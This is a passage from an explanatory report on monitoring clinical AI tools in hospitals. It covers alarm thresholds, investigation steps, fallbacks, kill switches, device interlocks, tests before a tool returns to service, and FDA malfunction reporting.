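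A guarantee that covers the whole life of the monitor delays detection even more. Halme and Koivunen explain that methods with this guarantee use limits that rise over time, so a fault that begins late can take very long to detect. For most hospitals, the expected number of false alarms per month is easier to use, because it translates directly into workload.

### Working back from the team's time

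A team that can properly investigate four alarms a month can allow about three false ones. Over 15,000 monthly checks, that is an average limit of 1 false alarm per 5,000 checks. The hospital can divide this allowance unequally. If five tools guide urgent treatment, their 1,500 monthly checks can keep the 1-in-1,000 limit and produce 1.5 false alarms. The other 45 tools then get a limit of 1 in 9,000 and produce the remaining 1.5.

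Dropping checks that nobody would act on also saves work without slowing the other checks. *IMPACC Monitoring*, from the University of California, San Francisco, describes how expert panels there scored proposed measures. Only those that scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility went forward.

An alarm threshold has to depend on the number of cases, so fixed cut-offs from the literature need care. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, for example, suggests an alert when accuracy differs between subgroups by more than ten percentage points. If a tool is 85% accurate in everyone and each of two groups has 50 patients, chance alone produces a gap that large in about 16% of reviews. With 1,000 patients in each group, chance almost never does, but a real gap of eight points would not trigger the alert.

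Published guidance offers little help with these choices. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of 39 sources, found one guideline, which contained little about specific measures or statistical methods. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* leaves the question of which measures should trigger action to future research.

### Alarm fatigue

People who receive mostly false alarms tend to stop responding. *AI Monitoring*, a post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement in the US, describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Its AUC was above the usual standard, but most of the patients it flagged as high-risk did not return. The post warns that a care team will quickly learn to ignore the alerts if it gets ten a week and only one or two are right. This is a prediction, but it fits the nurses'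 complaints that led the University of Michigan to pause its sepsis alerts in 2020.

Both examples concern patient alerts. Malfunction alarms go to fewer people, whose job may be to investigate them, so these people might tolerate a higher share of false alarms. But if only 6% of malfunction alarms are real, they would be less reliable than the alerts in the IHI example.

Too many alarms also delay investigation even when everyone remains diligent. If each alarm takes one person a day and a half to investigate, 16 alarms a month need 24 working days, and a month has about 21. The backlog then grows every month, and a real alarm waits longer and longer. With the CUSUM in the table, the hospital gets two or three alarms a month, which take about four days to investigate. The CUSUM also raises the alarm sooner for a small fault.

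### Who should receive the alarm

| Recipient | Speed | Knowledge | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside clinician | Can protect a patient within minutes | Knows the patient, but sees few cases and not the software | Already full |
| Central monitoring team | Within the hour if someone is on call, otherwise the next working day | Sees all patients, feeds and recent changes | Manageable if monitoring is part of the job |
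| Vendor | Depends on the contract | Knows the model and can compare hospitals, but may not see local data | Shared among many customers |

Clinicians are poor first recipients for most alarms. An informatics specialist interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* said that one nurse might notice that a tool had failed for a particular kind of patient, another might notice the same thing months later, and each would think it was a one-off. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports legal scholar Nicholson Price's view that rushed working conditions leave little room for careful oversight, and that clinicians should have clear and limited roles in it.

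Vendors are legally required to monitor their products, but the help they give hospitals varies. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025), one radiologist described a vendor that offered neither suggestions for monitoring nor a way to give feedback. Another said the hardest part was agreeing on which patient data the hospital could share. A third did not want vendors to "mark their own homework". *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that the vendor and hospital explicitly divide monitoring duties when they agree the purchase. The contract could set a time limit for answering an alarm and require notice of every update.

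That leaves a central team as the best default, provided that monitoring is part of its job. Interviewees in the responsibility-vacuum study doubted that existing IT departments could take it on, because those departments were busy keeping older software running. One interviewee, a machine-learning researcher, thought the work needed a new, well-paid role. According to IHI, some organisations assign each model to a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional. Together they have the knowledge an investigation needs, but each may assume that another has responded. One of them should therefore receive the alarm first, with a named deputy for nights and holidays.

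US rules require each certified hospital laboratory to appoint a director, who can delegate tasks but remains the single point of contact. One interviewee in the responsibility-vacuum study proposed the same arrangement for AI. The Digital Medicine Society similarly recommends a named steward for each model, supported by a safety board.

### Alarms that must reach clinicians at once

A malfunction alarm should go straight to clinicians if it would change what they do in the next hour. The two main cases are a tool that has stopped while staff still rely on it, and output that is probably wrong and directly affects treatment, such as a drug dose. In the first case, staff may take the absence of a sepsis alert as a sign that the patient is safe.

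Only checks that are almost never wrong should warn the wards automatically. For example, a warning could go out when the AI system stops sending its regular heartbeat signal and a check with a test patient also fails. For less certain alarms, the on-call investigator should decide within a fixed time, perhaps 30 minutes, whether to warn the wards. An alarm about a gradual shift in patients' ages can stay with the central team.

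The message has to be short enough to read between patients:

- *Which tool*, by the name staff see on the screen, and which of its outputs are affected.
- *Since when*, using the earliest plausible time if the exact start is unknown.
- *Which patients*, as a list that staff can open from the message.
- *What to do now*, such as checking a value by hand or ignoring a score.

An alarm message should also include a contact and the time of the next update. A data scientist can use "Model drift detected, PSI 0.31", but a nurse would not know what to do in response.

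### The investigation, step by step

The steps below start with quick checks and leave work that needs clinicians' time until the team knows where to look. If patients could be in immediate danger, the team should protect them without waiting to find the cause.

1. *Confirm the signal.* Recalculate the measure from the original records and rule out a fault in the monitor, a holiday or a change in the number of patients.
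2. *Check the feed.* Look at missing, late and repeated data, codes and units.
3. *Check for recent changes.* Search the hospital's change log and ask suppliers about theirs.
4. *Compare sites and subgroups.* Find out whether the problem follows a ward, device, software version or patient group.
5. *Review a sample of cases.* Have a clinician compare the output with the best available evidence about each patient.
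6. *Find affected patients.* List everyone whose data passed through the fault, including patients who have since left and those affected through other tools.
7. *Decide.* Choose whether to keep, restrict, repair or suspend the tool.
8. *Record.* Write down the cause, times, patients and decision, and whether the alarm was real.

#### An invented alarm from start to finish

A home-care programme follows 600 people with heart failure. Each morning they step on a scale that sends their weight through a phone app. An AI model combines their weight with other readings and alerts a nurse when fluid seems to be building up. It normally produces about 30 new alerts a day.

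A CUSUM monitor is set to detect a fall from 30 to 20 alerts a day. For Poisson counts, each day's score is 10 − 0.405 × the number of alerts. From Friday to Monday the model produces 22, 19, 21 and 19 alerts, which score 1.1, 2.3, 1.5 and 2.3. The sum reaches 7.2, above the limit of 6.9 (ln 1,000), and at 7 a.m. on Tuesday the monitor notifies Amira, the on-call data scientist. A daily control chart would not have raised an alarm, because its lower limit is about 14 alerts.

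Amira first confirms that the drop in alerts is real. The counts match the original logs, and the programme still has 600 patients who send readings every day, including weekends. Over the four days there were 81 alerts instead of the expected 120, a shortfall of 3.6 standard deviations.

The feed looks normal at first, with the usual number of messages, no missing values and plausible weights. Then she finds that 45% of the weights are identical to the previous day's, up from a typical 8%.

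The hospital's change log is empty. The app supplier confirms that it began releasing a new version on Thursday evening and that 240 patients have installed it. Amira would expect 48 alerts from these patients over the four days, but there were only 8. The other 360 patients had 73 alerts, against an expected 72.

By 8:15 she has enough to warn the nurses, although she doesn't yet know the cause:

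> Weight alerts from heart failure home monitoring may have been missing since 6 p.m. Thursday for 240 patients (list attached). Their weight may have changed without triggering an alert. Phone these patients today, starting with those marked urgent, and ask for the number on the scale. Alerts for other patients look normal. We will send the next update at noon. For questions, call Amira at extension 4410.

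A nurse phones a random sample of 20 patients on the list. In 18 cases the scale shows a different weight from the record, and two patients have gained more than 2 kg since Thursday. The supplier then finds that the new version keeps sending the last weight stored before the update, with a new timestamp each morning.

Amira searches by app version and date to find everyone affected, including patients without obvious symptoms. She also checks which other tools use the weights. One of them suggests doses of diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, and it has advised no dose change for 11 of the 240 patients. The team moves these 11 to the top of the urgent list.

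The clinical lead decides to stop using app weights for the 240 patients until the supplier has repaired the app and the team has tested it. The model stays on for everyone else because the comparison found no problem for them.

The record shows a detection delay of about four and a half days. It also shows that a daily check for repeated weights would have raised an alarm on Friday, so the team adds one. Staff log the fault as a patient safety event even if nobody was harmed, because the usual definition includes anything with the potential to cause harm (Duke-Margolis, 2026). Someone also has to tell the patients. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) proposes a framework for clinical AI that includes communication with patients and a route to redress.

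The order of the steps kept the team from choosing the wrong fix. If the team had seen only that alerts were too rare, it might have retrained the model or lowered its alert threshold. Neither would have restored the missing weights, and a lower threshold would have produced extra false alerts for the 360 patients whose data were correct. *High Time for Pathology AI* likewise treats retraining pathology tools as an option only after a team has found the root cause.

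### What happens in practice

Few hospitals seem to have a procedure like this. For the responsibility-vacuum study, Kellie Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 people, including clinicians, informatics specialists, computer scientists and legal experts. Most could describe particular model failures, but nearly all of those failures had been found by chance or through an improvised check. One computer scientist recalled a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months, which was discovered only because a researcher thought the data made no sense.

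Nearly all the interviewees knew that models get worse over time, so ignorance of the risk does not explain the lack of monitoring. They described pressure to adopt AI quickly and a fear of being left behind. Owens and colleagues also propose "strategic ignorance", meaning that an institution may gain from not looking because it is not always liable for harm it says it never knew about. The interviews show that people in the field see monitoring as neglected, but they are weaker evidence that hospitals avoid it on purpose, since few staff would know this or be willing to admit it.

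Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists in the US and Europe in spring 2024. Ten were not monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects were still being evaluated and not yet in routine use. The most common monitoring method was to compare AI results with radiologists' reports by hand. Some departments had a button for disagreeing with the AI, but busy radiologists often did not press it, and those who did tended to report the AI's errors but not its correct results. One radiologist had set aside unpaid time for monitoring.

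The radiologists also lacked an agreed definition of an "AI adverse event" and a clear route for reporting one. Without these, a radiologist who suspects a malfunction has to decide alone whether it counts and whom to call. Chow and colleagues chose radiologists with an interest in AI, and the interviewer already knew nine of them, so the sample probably included more enthusiasts than usual. Ordinary departments may have been monitoring AI less. However, monitoring may have increased since 2024, as more tools have gone into routine use.

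Wells and Park (2026) report in *AI Comes for Nursing* that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight vanishes once the software goes live. That goes further than the finding, because a study can leave out oversight that existed, especially if it was written soon after launch. The summary also doesn't name the review, so readers can't easily check how it chose the 12 studies.

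Some hospitals connect each measure to a person and an action. Stanford's monitoring plans state who must act, when staff review each measure, and what follow-up a change requires, according to Keyes and colleagues. Mayo Clinic acts on what its weekly reviews find. Both are large academic centres with their own data scientists. For hospitals with fewer resources, IHI proposes at minimum a fixed schedule, a stated list of measures, and thresholds that trigger a formal decision on whether to keep the tool. A small hospital could meet this minimum with a spreadsheet that has one row per measure, as long as each row includes the name and phone number of the person who must act.

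## Designing a safe response: fallback, shutdown and return to service

The nurses in the heart failure example could phone their patients until the supplier had repaired the app. Other AI tools have no obvious substitute, and a hospital that waits for an alarm before choosing one will have to do so in a hurry. A *fallback* is a procedure, set in advance, that replaces an AI system when it fails or the hospital suspends it.

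### Six responses, from mildest to most severe

| Response | Safe when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Label the output as doubtful | Staff can check the answer themselves, for example on the scan | Staff are rushed, or another program acts on the output |
| Withhold the output | Staff know it is missing and what to do instead | The gap looks like a normal result |
| Return to the last good version | The fault came in with an update | The fault is in the data feed |
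| Switch to a simpler score | The score doesn't use the faulty input | Staff no longer know how to use it |
| Hand the task to staff | Enough trained people are on shift | The hospital has cut the staff who used to do it |
| Stop the device | The patient can go without the treatment for a while | The patient depends on it from minute to minute |

The responses are ordered by how much they take away, which is a poor guide to how safe they are. A label takes away nothing, but it leaves a possibly wrong answer on the screen, and automation bias can still lead someone to act on it. A label also has no effect on other software that uses the answer. A dosing tool can't read a yellow banner above a kidney estimate, so the warning has to be attached to the value as data, and the tool has to reject any value that carries it.

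Returning to an earlier version repairs only faults that an update introduced. If lactate arrives in the wrong unit, last month's model will be just as wrong. A simpler score that leaves out lactate helps in that case. Nurses can add up points for pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure on paper even when the whole laboratory feed is down. With a closed product, the hospital may be unable to restore an earlier version unless the contract requires the supplier to keep it available.

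### Why "off" is not always safe

Staff come to rely on a tool that works. Suppose nurses on a ward used to spot 60 of every 100 deteriorating patients in time. With an AI model they spot 80, but they now check patients less often themselves. If someone switches the model off without telling them, their screen looks the same as it does when all the patients are well, so they keep checking less often and spot only 40, a third fewer than before the ward had any AI.

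These figures are invented, but regulators recognise the mechanism. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that adjust treatment automatically. Two of the hazards it lists matter most when the technology stops. One is complacency, which means that people watch a technology less closely because they have come to trust it. The other is the decay of skills that staff no longer practise.

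A suspended tool should leave a visible notice where its output used to be, such as "Sepsis score off since 14:10, use the paper chart". The hospital also has to remove old scores from the screen, because staff can mistake a low score from before the shutdown for a current one. If the fault allows it, staff should start the manual checks before anyone switches the tool off.

### When to suspend

An alarm rarely proves a malfunction, so the team has to decide under uncertainty. Let q be the probability that the tool is malfunctioning, B its benefit per day when it is sound, and H its harm per day when it is faulty, both compared with not having the tool. On average, each day with the tool on is worth

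(1 − q)B − qH,

and each day with it off is worth zero. The team should suspend the tool when

q > B ÷ (B + H).

If H is four times B, the threshold for shutdown is a 20% chance that the alarm is real. Under the loosest rule in the earlier comparison, 6% of alarms are real, so such an alarm calls for investigation rather than shutdown.

Suppose the probability of a malfunction is 6%, and the investigator spends a few minutes testing the system with a fictitious patient's data. This test fails in 90% of real malfunctions and in 5% of cases when nothing is wrong. A failed test therefore multiplies the odds of a malfunction by 18, which raises the probability to about 53%, and the team should suspend the tool. If the test passes, the probability drops below 1%.

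The simple rule assumes that a ward without the tool is no worse off than a ward that never had it. If the shutdown itself does harm C per day, the bar becomes

(B + C) ÷ (B + H).

On the ward described above, an unannounced shutdown does harm equal to the tool's normal benefit, 20 patients in every 100. C then equals B, and the threshold rises to 40%.

A good fallback lowers the bar. If a paper score preserves a share f of the tool's benefit, the bar is

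(1 − f)B ÷ (B + H).

With f at three quarters, that comes to 5%, so even the 6% alarm would justify switching to paper while someone investigates.

Nobody knows B and H exactly, but a team can agree on a rough ratio for each tool before launch. For a tool that only sorts a worklist, H might equal B, which gives a threshold of 50%. For a tool that sets drug doses, H might be 20 times B, which lowers the threshold to about 5%. A fault that affects one group of patients may not show up in the averages. The team can then suspend the tool for that group only, as it did for the 240 patients with the faulty app.

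### Severity levels and fallbacks in two trials

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes fallbacks used in two trials of phone apps that the team monitored. In both trials, an AI algorithm decided twice a day whether to send each participant a motivating message, and kept adjusting its decision rules as results came in.

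The first app, Oralytics, encouraged tooth-brushing in 79 dental patients in Los Angeles. Each used an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing for 70 days. The second, MiWaves, aimed to reduce cannabis use among 122 people aged 18 to 25, who reported on themselves in the app for 30 days.

The team's guidelines sort problems by severity.

| Level | Meaning | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
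| Red | Harms participants' experience or ruins the data | A participant gets an unreasonable number of messages | Repair at once |
| Yellow | Keeps the algorithm from learning or choosing properly | The algorithm can't get current data | Repair, but after any red problem |
| Green | Needs a record so that analysts can allow for it later | Staff have repaired a crash but not documented it | Write it down |

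A fallback can turn a red problem into a yellow one, because participants still get a reasonable service while the developers fix it. A fallback can't help if the team discovers the problem too late, such as when it learns only at the end of a week that someone received too many messages.

#### The fallbacks

Every morning the Oralytics algorithm planned the messages for all of a participant's remaining days, and the participant's phone stored the plan as a backup. An earlier version of the paper, *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), explains that the plan became cruder the further ahead it went. It used current data for the same day and partly guessed data for the rest of the first two weeks. After that, a virtual coin toss decided each message.

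If the connection failed, the phone followed its latest plan. If the algorithm couldn't build a plan, coin tosses replaced it from the first day. If data were missing or damaged, the algorithm recorded them but didn't learn from them.

MiWaves stored no plan on the phone. When its algorithm failed to make a decision, the central server chose at random. When the algorithm failed to update its rules, it kept using the previous ones.

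#### What went wrong

| Trial | Fault | What took over |
|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | The algorithm crashed, on two occasions | The plans on the phones, until a restart the next day |
| Oralytics | The algorithm lost its database, on three occasions | Coin tosses |
| Oralytics | Data were missing or damaged, on two occasions | The algorithm left them out of its learning |
| Oralytics | The server sent some phones blank plans | Nothing, until a repair the next working day |
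| MiWaves | The algorithm crashed during an update | The previous rules, until the next day's update |
| MiWaves | Travellers in other time zones missed a report, so data were lost | The algorithm left those decisions out of its learning |
| MiWaves | A participant got another's intervention | Nothing, until a repair within a day |

The last fault began when MiWaves staff removed participants who had joined fraudulently. Nobody updated the algorithm's list of participants, so it no longer matched the server's, and participant A received what the algorithm had chosen for participant B. Every component was still running, so a fallback triggered only by a crash would not have activated. The teams added a check to keep the two lists the same.

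The blank plans in Oralytics came from a server that didn't wait long enough to collect everyone's plan, although the algorithm was working correctly. Staff found the fault when they noticed how few participants had any messages scheduled. The fallback failed too, because the backup plans passed through the same server as the daily ones.

Trella and colleagues classed the swapped intervention as yellow and documented the blank plans at the green level. Both ratings look too mild under their own definition of red, since participants got the wrong messages or none. Such mild ratings matter little for tooth-brushing, but a hospital that adopts the scheme for drug doses should grade each fault by its effect on patients, regardless of which component caused it.

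During the MiWaves trial, the cloud computer twice ran so low on memory that the server malfunctioned and the algorithm and its database crashed. The developers added memory and set up an automatic red-level email for whenever memory use passed a limit. The email went out once later in the trial, and the developers added memory again, apparently in time to prevent a third crash.

Broad checks were quicker to build but made faults slower to trace. Oralytics had a single check for failed communication with the server, so its developers had to trace each cause by hand. The MiWaves team learned from this and wrote narrower checks, such as whether a request carried the right authorisation, which made faults faster to resolve.

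The trials show that simple fallbacks can keep a service going through crashes. Neither trial compared the alarms with a full list of faults, so the number of faults the monitors missed is unknown. Using a coin toss to decide whether to send a message was acceptable only because neither choice is harmful.

### AI that controls treatment directly

A closed-loop device measures something in the patient's body and automatically adjusts the treatment. FDA guidance recommends limits on the total dose and on how fast it can change. If the device detects a fault, it should enter a fallback mode, tell the user why, and never hinder anyone who wants to take over. The guidance is not binding and is not meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning. FDA advises manufacturers to discuss that part of a design with the agency.

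Two mechanisms put a device into its fallback mode or keep it from doing harm. A *watchdog timer* counts down, and a working program keeps resetting it before it reaches zero. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and switches the device to a safe default state, which depends on the drug being delivered. An *interlock* blocks an action unless a condition holds, as when a microwave oven won't run with its door open.

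#### An opioid pump that stops

After surgery, many patients control their own pain relief by pressing a button on a pump that delivers an opioid. Too much of the drug slows breathing and can stop it. Fazio and Firestone discuss a patient on such a pump who was awake until 02:45. Staff found the patient unresponsive at 04:05, and tests the next day confirmed brain death.

An interlock could use a pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures oxygen in the blood. When oxygen falls, a supervising computer orders the pump to stop. Missing readings are harder to handle. If the pump runs until it receives an order to stop, a broken connection leaves it running. It's safer if the pump runs only while it has permission, which expires unless the computer keeps renewing it.

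*Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* (Zhao and Yang, 2017) builds on a design in which the supervising computer regularly sends each device a short list of commands instead of a single one. For example, it might send the pump the list "allow, allow, stop" every ten seconds. Normally a new list arrives before the pump gets past the first command. If no new list arrives, the pump works through the one it has and stops 20 seconds after starting it. This also covers a lost oximeter signal, but only if the computer sends no new permission without a fresh reading.

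The supervising computer can itself fail, so Zhao and Yang propose running several copies. To withstand f faulty copies, the system needs 3f + 1 copies, and a device obeys a command only if f + 1 copies agree on it. Withstanding one faulty copy therefore takes four computers and two matching commands. This protects against broken hardware and attacks, but four copies of the same flawed algorithm would all issue the same wrong command. Zhao and Yang provide proofs but do not report a clinical test.

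Some interlocks also depend on the order of events. During laser surgery on the airway, oxygen from the ventilator can feed a fire. If the commands to reduce the oxygen and fire the laser go out together, one may arrive without the other. Zhao and Yang therefore propose that the computer reduce the oxygen first and enable the laser in a later round, once the ventilator has confirmed the change.

Stopping the pump doesn't remove the opioid already in the patient's body, so the pump also has to alert a nurse. If the pump stops only because the finger clip slipped off, the patient is left in pain for no reason. A short grace period would avoid many such stops. The interlock doesn't protect against a sensor that freezes at a healthy 97% unless it also checks that the readings vary. A patient on extra oxygen can keep a normal oxygen reading for some time while breathing slows, which is a reason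 to measure breathing as well.

Tan, Han and colleagues tested a pump that responds to a patient's oxygen level and heart rate, but their study of 19 patients after gynaecological surgery was far too small to show whether the pump prevents deaths.

#### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes can use an insulin pump guided by a glucose sensor. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood glucose, while a pump that stops for hours can lead to ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood. Stopping the pump is therefore a poor default. According to *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies*, all existing systems return to a preset background rate of insulin when the automation fails.

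A trial protocol for children and adolescents, *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility*, shows how the layers fit together:

- The algorithm has a maximum dose and suspends insulin when the sensor reads 4.3 mmol/L or less, or when glucose is falling rapidly.
- If the sensor or the phone running the algorithm drops out, the pump returns to its preset rate within 30 minutes.
- If the phone loses contact with the pump but the sensor still works, the pump's own cut-off stops insulin at a low reading, initially 3.9 mmol/L.

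The last layer matters because a preset rate doesn't adjust to the patient's condition. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* reports two cases of severe low blood glucose, each an hour after the system had lost its wireless link to the pump. Before the link failed, the algorithm had suspended insulin because it predicted low glucose. Exercise probably contributed in one case and a user's error in the other, and both people recovered. Two cases can't establish the cause, but designers should check what happens to a suspension when the link fails, because returning to the preset rate would restart the insulin.

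The preset rate can also be wrong for the person, and this error may go unnoticed while the automation corrects for it. The Austrian Diabetes Association's position paper, *Open-source technology in the treatment of people living with diabetes mellitus*, recommends frequent glucose checks whenever the system is in this mode.

Patients will probably see the fallback often. In *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness*, which covered one home system, connection and communication problems were the largest category of reported issues, at 27%. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* says it must be very clear to patients whether automatic control is working.

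#### Other defaults, and a hidden danger

Some devices hold their last setting. *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation* describes a device that automatically adjusted the sedative according to a measure of brain activity. When signal quality fell below 50%, the device alerted the nurse and kept aiming for the most recent drug level, which avoided a sudden stop that could have woken the patient.

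| Treatment | Default when data disappear | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid for pain | Stop and call a nurse | Pain, and the drug already given |
| Insulin | Return to the preset rate | The rate may not suit the patient's current state |
| Sedation | Hold the last level and alert a nurse | The patient's needs may change |

All of these defaults depend on the device detecting a fault, but a closed loop can also hide a problem while working as designed. FDA points out that a device can hold a measurement steady by making ever larger changes to treatment. A patient's blood pressure may look normal while the dose needed to maintain it keeps rising, and the usual low-pressure alarm does not sound. The device should therefore show current and past doses, with an alarm if necessary.

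### Who may stop a system and who may restart it

Hospitals have begun to plan for shutdown before they launch an AI tool, according to Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health in Indiana and other health IT leaders cited in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026). A *kill switch* is a control that stops an AI tool at once. UCHealth in Colorado has one for the AI agents that handle its scheduling and paperwork, according to a report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). The agents also have strict permissions and no access to ordering, which limits the damage they can do before anyone stops them.

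The off switch for a clinical tool should not only stop the program but also withdraw outputs that staff or other software have not yet acted on, notify everyone who relies on the tool, and leave the logs running so that investigators can see what happened.

Marcus Schabacker heads ECRI, a nonprofit helping the FDA develop ways to evaluate AI devices in use. In a November 2026 talk, he told buyers to settle the question "Who has the authority?" before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) divides this authority into the power to override a tool immediately, to suspend it across a unit, and to decide that it is safe to use again. The table below suggests one way to assign these powers.

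| Decision | Who can make it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Override the tool for one patient | Any clinician treating the patient | None, but record the reason afterwards |
| Suspend it on a unit | The nurse in charge or the on-call investigator | Danger to patients, or evidence above the agreed bar |
| Approve its return | The technical owner and the clinical owner together | Written results of the tests |

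One person can stop the tool, because a delay in the first hour can harm patients. Restarting it requires two people, since by then there is usually time for a second opinion.

Staff need explicit backing to override an AI system. Scientific American describes a case in which an AI warning led to an order, and a nurse objected because the patient's kidneys were damaged. Colleagues treated the objection as defiance. Schabacker also questioned how much protection formal human review provides, since a brief glance at an X-ray doesn't show how often reviewers catch serious errors. A hospital that relies on overrides should therefore measure how often staff override wrong outputs.

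People also hesitate to switch things off. In a podcast summarised in SeamlessMD's *Parkview's ACMIO Dr. Hasan Ahmad*, Ahmad says that nobody gets into trouble over an alert that fires too often, but everyone imagines the worst when someone proposes removing one. Parkview therefore gives one committee explicit authority to retire alerts. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) similarly says that oversight bodies need real authority to say no. Ahmad also recommends that every AI tool have a named owner and a numerical definition of failure before it goes live.

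Parkview cut its interruptive alerts by about 25%. Ahmad's evidence that this was safe is that "nothing bad happened". The notes mention safety monitoring during the cuts but give no results. A lack of complaints would be weak evidence of safety, because staff rarely notice a missing alert.

### Tests before return

A repair can fail, or cause new trouble when the tool comes back. Before approving a return, the team can work through these checks:

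1. *Repeat the failure.* Run the cases that went wrong through the repaired system and confirm that the results are now right.
2. *Test the whole path.* Send a fictitious patient's data from the source to the screen, and through any other tools that use the result.
3. *Clear the backlog.* A reconnected feed may deliver days of old messages at once, and the model must not treat them as new.
4. *Run it silently.* Compare hidden output with staff's own judgement for a few days.
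5. *Return in stages.* Start with one unit and keep the fallback ready.

In the heart failure example, the first morning after the repair would be misleading because every weight should differ from the previous day's outdated value. On the second morning, about 19 of the 240 weights (the normal 8%) should match the day before, compared with all 240 during the fault. The model may also send a burst of alerts as several days of weight gain appear at once. Many of these alerts will be correct, and the nurses need to know to expect them.

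Some closed-loop controllers add up past errors to decide how strongly to respond. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a review of devices that control blood pressure, explains that this sum can build up during a gap in the data. Unless the sum is limited or reset, the device can give too much of the drug when the signal returns. FDA recommends that the device ask the user what treatment they gave during the gap. Otherwise, it could repeat a dose the user has already given.

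### Downtime drills

A fallback that nobody has practised may not work when it is needed. *Healthcare Cyber Resilience* (2026), by the investment firm Team8, argues that health care has largely assumed that failures will be rare and that staff can return to manual work. It contrasts health care with Visa, which deliberately breaks its systems on regular "disaster days", and Netflix, which disables its servers at random. Hospitals can also practise for failures, but they can't disable a sepsis model at random, because a patient may need the alert.

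A safer drill takes place on one ward, with extra staff and the tool still running in the background. The score disappears from the nurses' screens, and they use the paper chart instead. An observer who can still see the score steps in if the nurses miss a high-risk patient. The drill measures how long staff take to notice the loss, how many high-risk patients they identify, and whether they can reach the person who decides on the restart. A drill at night is more informative because fewer of the staff on duty know the procedure.

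Staff may also lose access to the patient record. Parkview keeps a read-only copy on independent servers, and clinicians can open it on a phone when the main system or network is down (Becker's Hospital Review, *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records*). A drill should include opening that copy.

### Monitoring the monitor

When a monitor sends only alarms, staff who receive none can't tell whether it has crashed or found nothing wrong. In the Oralytics trial, the monitor sent emails only when it detected a problem, although staff also checked a dashboard every day. In the MiWaves trial, the monitor sent a daily summary of the algorithm's decisions as well as its alarms, so a missing summary gave staff a reason to investigate.

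A hospital can automate this by having the monitor send its own heartbeat to a separate service, ideally on another network. The service should be simple enough for a person to test by hand once a month, because otherwise it would need its own monitor.

A heartbeat signal shows that the monitor is running, but not that it can detect anything. An unexpected drop in false alarms can be a sign that it can't. If a team expects three a month and gets none for two months, the probability of that by chance is e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400. The monitor may have stopped receiving data, or someone may have loosened its alarm limits.

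Planting faults tests the monitor more directly. The team copies a day's data, introduces a known error such as lactate in the wrong unit, and runs the copy through the monitor. The faulty data must never reach the clinical system, and the people on call should know how to recognise a test. If the team plants 20 faults and the monitor catches them all, its detection rate for faults of that kind is probably at least 86%. The test also measures the detection delay, which neither trial reported. The trials' checks on the number of messages never fired, so a test with planted faults would have been useful to show whether they could.

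Investigators also need records that outlast the fault. FAMOS kept its raw data for only 30 days, which is too short. A clinic that needs six months to detect a loss of accuracy must keep its data for at least that long, plus the time needed to investigate. Daily counts take up little space, so a hospital can keep them for many years. Such long records can be useful, because the Brigham's amiodarone reminder had been failing for more than three years when someone noticed. For closed-loop devices, FDA suggests logging every mode change, clinician intervention and user entry. The hospital should keep old versions of the model, its thresholds and the monitor's settings with these logs, because without them nobody can reconstruct why an alarm did or didn't go off.

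## Reporting malfunctions beyond the hospital

A hospital can use its records to explain a fault on its own site, but other hospitals may be running the same software without knowing about the fault. In the heart failure example, the app that kept resending old weights probably did the same in every other programme that used it. Amira's team found the fault in four and a half days. Other programmes rely on a chain of reports, starting with the vendor, to learn about it without having to discover it themselves.

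### From the hospital to the vendor and the FDA

The vendor can usually reach other hospitals fastest, because it has a list of customers and can often repair every copy at once. But its support desk may treat the call as one customer's problem, or the vendor may repair the fault without telling other programmes that they have four days of wrong weights to review. The hospital should therefore ask in writing whether other customers are affected and when the vendor will tell them.

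US law doesn't require a hospital to make that call unless a patient has died or been seriously injured. The Medical Device Reporting regulation sets these deadlines, counted from when the hospital or manufacturer becomes aware of the event:

| Event | Hospital's duty | Manufacturer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Tell the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days | Tell the FDA within 30 calendar days |
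| Serious injury | Tell the manufacturer within 10 working days | Tell the FDA within 30 calendar days |
| Malfunction without injury | None | Tell the FDA within 30 calendar days if a repeat would probably cause death or serious injury |
| Event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public | As above | Tell the FDA within 5 working days |

Home health care groups have the same reporting duties as hospitals, but doctors' offices do not. Price (2026) points out in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that individual clinicians and patients have no direct legal duty to report.

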